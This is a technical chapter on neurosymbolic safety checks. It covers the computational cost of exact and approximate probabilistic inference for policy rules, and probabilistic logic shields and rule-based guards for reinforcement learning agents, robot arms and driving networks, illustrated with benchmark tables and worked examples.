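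Ranking rules in a few strict tiers and weighting them within each tier seems better than using either method alone. Rulebooks allow this, since a designer can combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ordered groups. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules at the time. They put human safety first but consider every other priority open to debate, and they argue that regulators should set the order of the safety and liability rules after public discussion. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, instead adjusts the order to match human judgements. Its algorithm repeatedly swaps the two rule groups whose exchange most improves agreement with people's choices between outcomes, and stops when no swap helps. The adjusted orders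 agreed with those choices significantly better than the original order did, but they also reproduce any mistakes in those choices.

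## Computing the answer fast enough

In the driving comparison, the planner with strict priorities took about six times as long as the weighted one. In a moving car, a better plan can arrive too late to use, and chatbot users won't wait long for a moderation check. The reasoner's running time depends on several separate tasks.

The system first produces the ground rules, a step called grounding, which it repeats whenever the objects change. Exact inference then adds up the weights of the possible worlds. Many systems do this by compiling the ground rules into a circuit once, then evaluating the circuit for every new input. Training repeats the evaluation for every example on every pass over the data. Running times can differ so much between these steps that a system finishes one in milliseconds and never finishes another.

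### Too many ground rules

A rule might make message A unsafe if A quotes B, B quotes C and C is unsafe. Because the rule has three variables, 1,000 messages produce a billion ground rules (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). A computer that lists a million per second needs about 17 minutes to list them all before it can start reasoning, and more than 11 days if there are 10,000 messages.

Few of these ground rules matter if the system already has a record of which messages quote which. If each message quotes at most one other, there are at most 1,000 chains to consider, and every other ground rule holds automatically because its condition is false. Finding those chains without listing all billion ground rules is the hard part.

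Alchemy, the reference software for Markov logic, used nested loops to search for each rule's groundings, the copies of the rule with constants in place of variables. In *Tuffy*, Niu, Ré and colleagues (2011) used a database instead, because databases are good at matching rows across tables. They ran both programs on a 2.4 GHz Intel Core 2 with 4 GB of memory.

| Task | Objects | Rules | Alchemy, grounding (s) | Tuffy, grounding (s) |
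|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict who advises which student | 302 | 94 | 48 | 6 |
| Extract fields from citations | 2,600 | 1,000 | 13 | 13 |
| Classify papers by topic | 51,000 | 15 | 3,913 | 40 |
| Find duplicate citations | 510 | 3,800 | 23,891 | 106 |

The slowest task had only 510 objects, so the number of objects alone doesn't reliably predict running time. Memory was also a problem. In the paper-classification task, Alchemy used 2.8 GB of memory to produce 4.8 MB of ground rules, while Tuffy used 19 MB. When Niu and colleagues doubled the size of the duplicate-citation task, Alchemy ran out of memory and crashed.

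After grounding, both programs look for the most probable world by repeatedly picking a broken ground rule at random and flipping the truth value of one of its predicates. If the ground rules fall into groups that share no predicates, Tuffy searches each group separately and keeps the best result for each. The citation-extraction task has 5,341 such groups, and Niu and colleagues calculate that a single search over all of them would need at least 2²⁰⁰ more steps to do equally well. Moderation often has this structure, since most messages have no rule connecting them. But a safety argument based on MAP inference needs a solver that can prove no more probable world exists, which a random search can't do.

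### Why exact probabilities are hard

*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) distinguishes three problems. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any world obeys the rules, and model counting is the problem of finding how many do. Weighted model counting means adding up the weights of those worlds, and in a neurosymbolic system the weights come from a neural network. The 0.426 in the three-action example was a weighted model count over eight worlds.

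Weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. In Sudoku, for example, anybody can check a completed 9-by-9 grid in a minute or two, but there are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the grid, and about 6.67 × 10²¹ of them are valid. Every known method for weighted model counting takes exponential time in the worst case.

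Many sets of rules are far from the worst case. Take the rule that a message gets exactly one action. Instead of listing the worlds, a program can go through the actions one at a time and keep two running totals: the probability that none has applied so far, and the probability that exactly one has. For an action with score p, the updates are

$$\text{one}\leftarrow\text{one}\,(1-p)+\text{none}\,p,\qquad \text{none}\leftarrow\text{none}\,(1-p)$$

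where the first update uses the old value of "none". Starting from none = 1 and one = 0, the scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 take "one" to 0.7, then 0.46, then 0.426, which is the correct answer. With 20 actions, this takes 60 multiplications instead of a sum over a million worlds.

Knowledge compilation, the technique that semantic loss uses, finds shortcuts like this automatically and builds them into a circuit. The circuit's size determines how long each evaluation takes, and its structure depends only on the rules. A new message or a different weight on an existing rule changes only the input numbers, but adding a rule means compiling again.

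Compilation does the hard computation in advance, but that computation may still be infeasible. Compiling is #P-hard, and the resulting circuit can be exponentially large. *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022) argues that practical constraints often contain enough repeated sub-problems to make compilation feasible. But it can quickly become infeasible as a problem grows. The circuit for a 4-by-4 Sudoku grid has 2,408 nodes. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), the kind of compiler that semantic loss relies on already fails at 6 by 6, and no existing compiler can handle 9 by 9.

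### Grouping objects that are alike

Lifted inference saves time by treating objects as interchangeable. Suppose a rule of weight w encourages every pair of n messages to share a label, and every message has the same unsafe score s. There are 2ⁿ worlds, but all the worlds with k unsafe messages have the same weight. The rule holds for k² + (n − k)² ordered pairs in each of them, counting each message paired with itself, so

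$$Z=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,s^k(1-s)^{n-k}\,e^{w(k^2+(n-k)^2)}$$

For 1,000 messages, this sum has 1,001 terms instead of about 10³⁰¹.

Lifted inference, like lifted training, loses much of its saving when a classifier scores each message differently. Its general guarantee also covers only rules with at most two variables, which excludes the rule about chains of quotations. Lifted inference is therefore more useful for studying how a set of rules behaves as the number of objects grows than for checking individual messages.

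### What PSL gives up for its speed

PSL searches for the lowest total penalty instead of counting worlds. This search is a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck at an answer that is only locally best. The solver in Bach, Huang and colleagues (2013), *Hinge-loss Markov Random Fields*, gives each ground rule its own copy of the variables it mentions. It solves a small problem for each rule separately, averages the copies, and repeats until the copies agree.

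The researchers compared PSL with discrete MLNs built from the same rules. The tasks were to classify papers in two citation networks, Citeseer and Cora, and to predict which users of the review site Epinions trust each other. The table gives average inference times in seconds on a single thread.

| Dataset | Size | PSL, linear penalties | PSL, squared penalties | Discrete MLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
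| Citeseer | 3,312 papers | 0.46 | 0.42 | 110.96 |
| Cora | 2,708 papers | 0.50 | 0.70 | 184.32 |
| Epinions | 2,000 users | 0.28 | 0.32 | 212.36 |

PSL was hundreds of times faster, but part of the gap arose because the two programs computed different things. PSL found the single best set of truth values, while the MLN ran 2,500 rounds of random sampling to estimate probabilities. PSL didn't lose accuracy on these tasks. Its best result on Cora was 81.8%, compared with 79.7% for the best MLN.

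PSL's speed is less useful when a policy needs a probability, because the truth values PSL computes generally aren't probabilities. Computing averages over PSL's distribution requires solving a large integral, which Bach and colleagues call intractable.

Rounding PSL's truth values can also break a hard rule. If a rule requires the system to block a message or escalate it, truth values of 0.5 for both actions satisfy the rule completely, but a system that acts only on values above 0.5 would do neither. PSL also has to ground its rules, so the billion ground rules about quotations become a billion penalties unless something removes the irrelevant ones first.

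### Neural systems and the digit test

Neurosymbolic researchers often measure speed with the handwritten-digit addition test, using longer and longer numbers. Adding one digit to each of the two numbers multiplies the number of possible worlds by 100, so the test is a convenient way to find the length at which a method stops working.

In *DPNL*, Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) ran several systems on a workstation with a 12-core Intel Xeon processor and no GPU. The table shows the average reasoning time per training example, in seconds. Training had to finish within 24 hours, or 48 hours for eight digits.

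| System | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, exact | 0.478 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 0.030 | 0.478 | 6.13 | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.265 | 1.94 |
| A-NeSI, learned approximation | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

DeepProbLog first builds a complete logical record of every way to reach the answer, then compiles it. Instead of building that record, DPNL gives a value to one predicate at a time and checks whether the rules already settle the answer. If they do, it doesn't need to examine the remaining predicates. This is much faster, but each extra digit still makes exact DPNL 13 to 16 times slower. If that continued, eight digits would take about two days per example.

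A faster processor helps with a different part of the problem. Earlier systems evaluated circuits one node at a time, which was even slower on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *KLay*, rearranged the nodes into layers so that a GPU can compute a whole layer at once. They used an Nvidia RTX 4090 and an Intel i9-13900K. For the 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, the circuit has 1.1 million nodes, and one training step on 128 examples fell from 11.5 seconds to 0.0016. The neural network took 0.0028 seconds, so the reasoning was no longer the slow part. (Ahmed and colleagues report a size of 10¹⁰ for their Warcraft constraint, so compiled size presumably depends heavily on the encoding and on what one counts.)

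KLay also cut DeepProbLog's training time on two-digit addition from 323 seconds per pass to 1.3. But the circuit grows from 776 nodes for one digit to 12,660 for two and 1,015,867 for three, which is too fast for any GPU to keep up with for long.

*A-NeSI* (2022) replaces the counting with two neural networks that learn to predict its result. Its running time grows almost linearly with the number of digits, and it has handled numbers of up to 15 digits. In Valentin and colleagues' short training runs, it reached at best 66% accuracy at four digits, against 83% for DPNL, though *A-NeSI* reports 92.6% after much longer training. To generate training examples, the method needs a prior, an assumption about which combinations of scores are likely. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls this a significant limitation. It is a particular problem for safety, because the networks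 will have had the least training on the unusual combinations that most worry a designer.

None of these tests used a safety policy. Valentin and colleagues tested DPNL on adding digits, identifying leaves, checking Sudoku grids and calculating whether a path exists through a network with uncertain links. Maene and colleagues used random formulas, Sudoku, paths and hierarchies of labels. The hierarchies are probably the closest to moderation, where a message in a subcategory also belongs to the category above it. The path problem resembles a rule about messages that descend from a banned document, and ProbLog timed out on it with only seven points in the network.

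A typical policy may well be easier than these puzzles. Nearly all of the requirements that Hong and colleagues could enforce in code need only a simple check on one tool call. In ShieldAgent, fixing the facts leaves only two worlds per action, so nearly all of the roughly 30 seconds it takes per sample must go to establishing those facts. But a policy with many linked, uncertain predicates could be as hard as Sudoku, and the published tests don't show how often that happens.

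### What approximation does to a safety claim

Suppose a system has 20 yes-or-no labels, each with a probability of 0.1, and a policy requires that no two apply together. If the labels are independent, the probability of compliance is 0.39. A common approximation treats the 190 pairwise rules as independent of each other and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.99¹⁹⁰, or 0.15. A system that acts when the probability of compliance is at least one third would therefore wrongly decline to act, and its output would not show the error. Comparing an approximate probability with a cut-off is unreliable unless the size of the error is known.

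*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* tested this shortcut on Sudoku and found its errors unpredictable. In one version, the estimated number of valid grids was practically zero. The paper's alternative stores the constraint as a chain of small matrices, one per variable, and compresses them whenever they grow too large. Its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate, even on 9-by-9 grids, and some versions have a limit on the error. But a few heavily compressed versions got the overall probability nearly right while doing badly at telling valid grids from invalid ones.

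The shortcut did much less damage in training. On visual Sudoku, networks trained with it recognised close to 99% of the digits, about the same as with the better methods. It did worse when separate rules had to use the same hidden value, such as the digit carried over in an addition.

Random sampling gives a probabilistic guarantee. Dubray, Schaus and Nijssen (2024) explain in *Anytime Weighted Model Counting with Approximation Guarantees for Probabilistic Inference* that such methods typically keep the estimate within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, with probability 1 − δ. If ε is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.30, the true value should be between 0.25 and 0.36. But if δ is 0.05, up to one estimate in twenty could miss by more than this factor, or 50,000 in a million messages.

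Their own method searches through the worlds and keeps a lower and an upper bound that are correct no matter when the search stops. They tested it on Bayesian networks and on the reliability of networks with uncertain links. ApproxDPNL, the version of DPNL that can stop early, applies the same idea to a neural network's outputs.

Suppose a message is unsafe if it contains self-harm instructions, or if it contains a threat and names a target. The scores are 0.2 for instructions, 0.3 for a threat and 0.5 for a target. The search starts with bounds of 0 and 1 and narrows them each time it determines whether the message is unsafe in a group of worlds.

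| Worlds settled | Their probability | Verdict | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.20 | unsafe | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| No instructions, no threat | 0.56 | not unsafe | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| No instructions, threat, target | 0.12 | unsafe | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| No instructions, threat, no target | 0.12 | not unsafe | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the system can allow the message after the second row, because the upper bound is already 0.44. With a cut-off of one third, the interval contains the cut-off until the last step. If time runs out before then, the answer could be on either side of the cut-off, and the system can abstain and, for example, send the message to a human reviewer or slow the car down. The fallback must not be to allow the action, because anyone who found inputs that take a long time to resolve could then use them to get past the check.

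The acceptable interval width depends on the cut-off. An interval 0.02 wide is usually narrow enough for a cut-off of one third, but it cannot show that the probability of a collision is below one in a thousand. The bounds also cover only error in the calculation. If the detector is badly calibrated, or if two scores that DPNL treats as independent come from the same mistake, the system can certify a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

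Refusals could be frequent when time is short. Valentin and colleagues tested DPNL on 9-by-9 visual Sudoku with up to 200 seconds per grid, and it judged 75.7% of the grids correctly, compared with about half for guessing. A small change in the time limit can also change accuracy sharply. When they trained the system on 4-by-4 grids, its accuracy was 53% with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example and 88% with a limit of 0.08 seconds. Marra and colleagues suggest other fallbacks for when full certification is not feasible, such as certifying individual components or giving guarantees only for stated operating conditions.

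### Estimating feasibility before building

A designer can estimate by hand whether grounding a rule is practical. The first step is to multiply the numbers of objects that each variable can stand for, using the largest deployment the system might face. The designer then counts how many of those ground rules remain after the known facts eliminate the rest. If a billion shrinks to a few thousand, a database can probably do the grounding. If the rule's conditions are uncertain, most of the billion may remain, and the designer should rewrite the rule or limit which objects it can connect.

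The next step is to draw a line between any two uncertain predicates that appear in the same ground rule. Predicates with no path between them belong to separate problems, and the largest connected group determines the computing time. A group of 20 yes-or-no predicates has about a million worlds, which a computer can add up directly. For a larger group, computing time depends less on the number of predicates than on how many the reasoner must track at once.

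| How the predicates connect | Combinations to handle |
|---|---|
| 1,000 separate messages, 10 predicates each | 1,024 per message |
| A chain of 1,000 predicates, each linked to the next | about 4,000 in total |
| A 30-by-30 grid, each linked to its neighbours | about a billion per step |

The chain is easy because the reasoner can discard each predicate after processing the next one, much as the exactly-one calculation keeps only two totals. On the grid, it has to keep track of a whole row, which has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations of truth values. A shield that checks several future steps also needs a separate copy of the uncertain predicates for each step.

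If the drawing looks manageable, the designer should compile the real rules at three or four small sizes and record the circuit's size each time. Steady growth is a good sign. If the circuit grows 16-fold and then 80-fold, as it did for digit addition, and the deployment is several steps larger, exact inference won't work at that size.

Finally, the designer should time the whole system, including the neural networks, on the hardware it will use. The test should cover the slowest inputs as well as the average, because a single late answer can cause a car to crash. The designer should estimate training time separately. At 6.13 seconds per example, one pass over 10,000 examples takes 17 hours. If the system will use certified bounds, the designer should also count how many realistic inputs still have an interval that contains the cut-off when time runs out, because all of those inputs will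 go to the fallback, which must be able to handle that many.

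## Constraining the actions of robots, vehicles and other learned agents

A driving agent picks a new action several times a second, and each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a moderation system judges one message at a time. An action that is safe now can therefore leave the agent with no safe action a moment later. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy. The policy here is the function, usually a neural network, that gives each available action a probability. Early in training the policy is close to random, so the agent will often break safety requirements unless something prevents it.

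A shield checks an agent's actions against a safety specification before the agent carries them out. Older shields classify every action as safe or unsafe and make the agent choose again until it picks a safe one. They do this by rounding the detectors' outputs, so a 0.6 probability of fire becomes certain fire and a 0.4 probability becomes no fire. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) keeps the probabilities and uses them to reweight the policy.

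### Reweighting the policy

Their shield is a ProbLog program with three parts: the policy's probability for each action, the detectors' probabilities for facts such as an obstacle ahead, and rules that derive whether the agent is safe. From these the program computes the probability that each action is safe. The shield multiplies each action's original probability by that number and then renormalises:

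$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b P(\text{safe}\mid s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}$$

Here s is the current state, and π(a|s) and π⁺(a|s) are the probabilities of action a before and after shielding. The denominator is the probability that the original policy acts safely. The formula is Bayes' rule, so the shielded policy is the original policy conditioned on the outcome being safe.

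In Yang and colleagues' example, a car's detectors detect an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, on the left with probability 0.2 and on the right with probability 0.5. Under one rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating therefore causes a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and is safe with probability 0.28. Suppose also that turning towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking or doing nothing never does.

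| Action | Before shielding | Probability safe | Product | After shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.19 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.15 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.19 |

The probability that the car acts safely rises from 0.52 to 0.68, but accelerating is still the most likely action, even though it would probably cause a crash and the car could brake instead. A shield that blocked every action less than 90% safe would leave only braking and doing nothing.

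The result also depends heavily on the original policy. If the network gives accelerating a probability of 0.999 and braking 0.001, the shielded car brakes only 0.4% of the time. An action that the network gives zero probability stays at zero, however safe it is.

The program does not represent how bad a crash would be, so it treats hitting a traffic cone and hitting a child the same unless the designer writes separate rules for them and handles those rules differently.

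Conditioning on safety has the same side effect that the moderation rule had on m1. It lowers the probability of an obstacle ahead from 0.80 to 0.66, because worlds without obstacles are safer. This does no harm here, since the shield uses only the action probabilities from the conditioned program. Any other component that needs the probability of an obstacle should use the detector's original estimate.

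### What the safety proof covers

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one according to the program. Write p_a for the probability that action a is safe. The original policy is safe with probability Σπ(a)p_a, the average of p_a over the actions. Substituting the shielded probabilities into the same average gives

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi(a)\,p_a^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,p_a}\;\ge\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,p_a$$

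The inequality holds because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, a case of Jensen's inequality. The improvement equals the variance of p_a divided by its average. In the car example, the improvement is 0.083/0.52, or about 0.16, the rise from 0.52 to 0.68. If every action is equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing.

The proof concerns the program's own probabilities. If the detectors miss the obstacle ahead and report one on the left that isn't there, reweighting moves probability from a safe turn to a dangerous acceleration. The proof also covers only one state at a time, so a policy that is safer at every step according to a one-step program can still take the car somewhere more dangerous.

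When no action has any chance of being safe, the formula divides zero by zero and the shield has no output. The designer has to supply a fallback, such as an emergency stop, which the proof does not cover.

A situation in which every action is almost certainly unsafe is easier to miss. Suppose five actions are equally likely, braking is safe with probability 0.02, and each of the others is safe with probability 0.01. After renormalisation, braking has a probability of one third and the others one sixth each, which looks ordinary. The danger is visible only in the denominator, which is 0.012. A controller should therefore monitor the denominator and switch to the fallback when it is too low.

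### Training through the shield

A shield that rejects actions can keep the agent from finding the best policy, because the algorithm updates the network as though it had chosen freely among all the actions, when the shield had removed some of them. The probabilistic shield is a differentiable formula, so training can adjust the network through it. Yang and colleagues show that their method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state.

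When the information is imperfect, the agent sometimes takes an unsafe action, earns a reward and learns to repeat it. To counter this, Yang and colleagues add a safety gradient, which trains the network to reduce the semantic loss −ln P(safe) of the shielded policy. In the car example, the loss is −ln 0.68, or 0.39. The program computes the safety of every available action, so the network can learn that accelerating is dangerous without a crash.

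A coefficient α sets how much the safety gradient counts relative to the reward. Raising it doesn't always make the agent safer. On the harder of two simulated racing tracks, violations on a normalised scale were 0.17 with α at 0.5 but 0.77 with α at 5, compared with 0.55 for an agent with no shield. The best values of α were generally between 0.1 and 1. With noisy sensors, the full method had 25.5% fewer violations than the safety gradient alone and 15.5% fewer than the shielded reward gradient alone.

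Yang and colleagues note that the network learns to make the *shielded* policy optimal, so a team that removes the shield after training, perhaps to save computing time, will be running a policy that was not optimised for use without it.

### Results in three simulated games

The experiments used three simple games. In Stars, an agent on a 15-by-15 grid collects stars and avoids stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, a car has to stay off the grass. Each game had an easier and a harder version, and Yang and colleagues trained every agent for 600,000 steps with five random seeds.

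They compared their method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm given no safety information, and with VSRL, which uses a shield that rejects actions. A variant, ε-VSRL, lets any action through with a small probability. The table shows normalised violations accumulated over training with noisy sensors.

| Task | PPO, no shield | VSRL | ε-VSRL | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
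| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report 51.3% fewer violations than PPO overall, 24.5% fewer than VSRL and 13.5% fewer than ε-VSRL. (Averaging the rows of the table gives a 58% reduction against PPO, so they presumably averaged in another way.) The agents' rewards were also 4.5% higher than PPO's.

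The advantage varies widely between games. In the easiest one, rejecting actions worked just as well. In Car Racing, the rejecting shield did worse than no shield on the smoother track, and across both tracks it caused 18% more violations than PPO, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detect where the grass is but not how fast the car is moving, so the rules are often wrong about which action is safe, and the rejecting shield does not let the agent override them. This is good evidence for soft enforcement when the predicates leave out something important, although adding speed to the predicates would be a more direct fix.

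The sensor noise was also mild. The sensors were neural networks that classified simple game images with over 99% accuracy, a much easier task than interpreting camera images in fog.

### Looking further ahead

Pacman had the most violations left after shielding. A ghost can be out of reach now and unavoidable in two moves, so the shield has to account for future steps. Each additional step needs more sensors and a larger program, and Yang and colleagues measured this overhead.

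| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation (s) | Evaluation (s) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | not reported |

Looking three steps ahead instead of one removes about 30% of the violations. At four steps, the circuit is 45 times larger than at three and takes 27 seconds to evaluate. If each of the 600,000 training steps needed one evaluation, training would take about 190 days. Compilation isn't the obstacle, because it happens only once. A faster processor would make four steps feasible, but planning for a car travelling at 50 km/h has to cover several seconds, which is dozens of steps.

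Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, replace most of this computation with learning. Their agent chooses between options, which are behaviours lasting many steps, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The shield reweights options in the same way that the original reweights single actions. To do this it needs the probability that a whole option will be safe, which satisfies

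$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s')+(1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

where a is the option's next action, s′ is the state it leads to, and β_o(s′) is the probability that option o ends there. If the option ends, only the safety of a counts. If it continues, the shield multiplies the safety of a by the safety of the rest.

A second network, the safety critic, learns these values from experience. Suppose its estimate for the current state is 0.90, the next action has a 0.99 probability of being safe, the option continues, and the estimate for the following state is 0.80. The target is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate from 0.90 to 0.889. The ProbLog program still evaluates only single steps, so its circuit stays small.

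Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities assumes that they are independent given the path. For twenty steps that are each 99% safe, the product is 0.82. If the 1% risk at each step comes from the same doubt about one sensor, the true probability that the whole path is safe could be close to 0.99, and the critic's estimate would be far too low.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid, with ten random seeds. On the larger map, pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours and a military zone is always forbidden, so the agent has to take a long detour. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than one that chose options without a safety mechanism, and 83% fewer than one trained with an automatically adjusted penalty. Those two were the only baselines that reliably reached the goal. The agent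 with the original one-step shield committed few violations but never learned the route.

Ascari and colleagues compared the option shield directly with the one-step shield on a smaller map, where the agent has to repeat its previous move 30% of the time. Both kinds of shielded agent reached the goal, but the option shield had 75% fewer violations when the critic learned during training and 98% fewer when it was trained beforehand. On the larger map, having the critic learn during training made training take about a third longer on an ordinary laptop.

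These are large gains for little computation, but they depend on correct rules, noise-free sensors and options supplied by the researchers. The safety of an option is also now a learned estimate, so a critic trained on few examples of a dangerous situation may misjudge it. An agent that has committed to reaching the next intersection needs another check in case a pedestrian steps out on the way.

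### Several agents, each with its own shield

In a warehouse with dozens of robots, what is safe for one depends on what the others do. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a separate ProbLog shield. They consider one joint policy at least as safe as another if every agent is at least as safe by its own shield's measure, and prove that a shielded joint policy is at least as safe as the unshielded one. The guarantee holds in expectation, so individual steps can still be unsafe.

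When each agent is checked separately, computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but requirements on the group are left out. If a rule forbids two robots from entering a corridor together, each robot's shield has to predict what the other robot will do. If both shields predict that the other robot will wait, they can let both robots enter.

The experiments used four games about cooperation, with five seeds. In a grid version of the stag hunt, two agents earn a large reward if they catch a stag together, a penalty if one tries alone, and a small reward for picking plants. Unshielded agents caught 0.09 stags per episode. A shield that required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag raised this to 12.8, and one that required it more generally raised it to 77.3. Rewards in the final evaluation were 16 without a shield, 80 with the first shield, and 393 with the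 second.

"Safe" here means following a norm that the designers chose and the games reward. When Chatterji and Acar changed a public goods game so that contributing lost money, the group became poorer as more agents had shields that steered them towards contributing. The shields steer agents effectively whether or not the rule is good.

When shielded and unshielded agents shared network parameters, the unshielded agents also became more cooperative, because the safety gradient changed the shared parameters. In a stag hunt with five agents, shielding two was enough for a clear effect. This could help a company that can't install a shield on every machine, but the unshielded agents have only learned a tendency to cooperate, and nothing checks their actions.

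### Changing a rule after training

Safety requirements change, and retraining an agent for each new one is slow. AIhub's *Relational neurosymbolic Markov models* (2026) describes a model that represents a situation as relations between objects, such as hit(robot, tnt), and predicts how these relations change over time. Lennert De Smet and Gabriele Venturato trained it on sequences from MiniHack, a simple dungeon game. After training, they added a rule forbidding the player from entering the right-hand part of the room. In the sequences the model then generated, the player stayed out of that area, even when the given actions would have led there.

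The rule constrains only the model's predictions. A real robot could still cross an invisible line where the model predicts that the player stops. The model could still be useful for planning, because a planner could search only the futures that the new rule allows. The comparison models, including a transformer, would have needed retraining on data that already followed the rule.

### Learned predicates for a robot arm

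Most of the games supply clean predicates such as fire(left). A household robot has to recognise that it is pointing a knife at somebody, which is hard to define by measurement. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, which learns such predicates from photographs. Experts write the rules, for example that a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person. The rules have no weights, but the predicates take values between 0 and 1 to express uncertainty. The system multiplies these values for "and" and takes a smooth maximum for "or".

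Training labels can indicate only whether a scene satisfies each rule. The error passes back through the rule to the predicates, so a network can learn the wrong meaning for a predicate. Ye and colleagues checked for this by testing eight predicates separately, and NEUPRO was more accurate than two vision-language models. However, five test images per predicate are too few to rule out occasional confusion.

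On seven tasks combined, NEUPRO classified 92% of scenes correctly, compared with 55% for the better vision-language model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 was not trained on the dataset and is much smaller than the leading models, so a fairer comparison is with ordinary classifiers that Ye and colleagues trained separately for each task. These scored between 79% and 98%, and NEUPRO scored between 92% and 100% on the same tasks.

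The benefit of the rules was clearest when the same position was dangerous for one object and harmless for another. For example, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, but a towel is fine. NEUPRO got every such case right because the designers had supplied the fact that cups are hard. Without the rules in its prompt, Qwen3.5 labeled almost every case safe, so it was right about 96% of the soft objects and none of the hard ones.

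The photographs come from a real robot, but Ye and colleagues report no test in which NEUPRO controlled one. NEUPRO processes single still images, so it can't detect whether a knife is moving towards or away from somebody. If the object detector misses the knife, no rule about knives applies. An accuracy of 92% would also be far too low for the only safeguard on a robot that checks its surroundings several times a second.

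### Hard limits on a driving network

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds five hard rules to a driving network that is already trained. The network, TransFuser v6, converts camera, lidar and radar data into a steering command and a longitudinal command, which ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Four of the rules cap the longitudinal command, one each for obstacles, speed limits, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth limits steering at high speed. Like the shield in EvoPlan, the guard replaces an unsafe action rather than reweighting a set of alternatives.

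The limits come from braking distances. A car that can brake at rate a and has distance d left can stop in time from any speed up to

$$v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{2ad}$$

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 10 metres if it is travelling at no more than 10 metres per second. If the car is 10 metres from the stop line and going faster than this, the red-light rule requires braking in proportion to the excess speed. The guard then finds the permitted command closest to the network's proposal. If the network proposes 0.6 and the rules set upper limits of 0.2 and −0.3, the guard sends −0.3 and leaves the steering unchanged.

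This design avoids most of the conflicts found in other rule sets. The four longitudinal rules set only upper limits on speed, so obeying the strictest one satisfies the rest, and full braking satisfies them all. Adding a rule against braking in front of an ambulance would remove this protection, because that rule would set a lower limit.

Uncertainty still enters only through the red-light limit, which the guard scales by its confidence that the light is red. When that confidence is low, the car brakes gently instead of stopping fully. If the light is in fact red, the car may end up in the middle of the junction.

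Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard only in the CARLA driving simulator, on 100 pairs of short routes with three seeds. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one uses familiar objects and the other unfamiliar ones. With the guard, the car completed 81.3% of the unfamiliar routes cleanly, up from 70.7% without it. On the familiar routes, the share fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard and those with it from the researchers' own runs, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

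| Share of routes with | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

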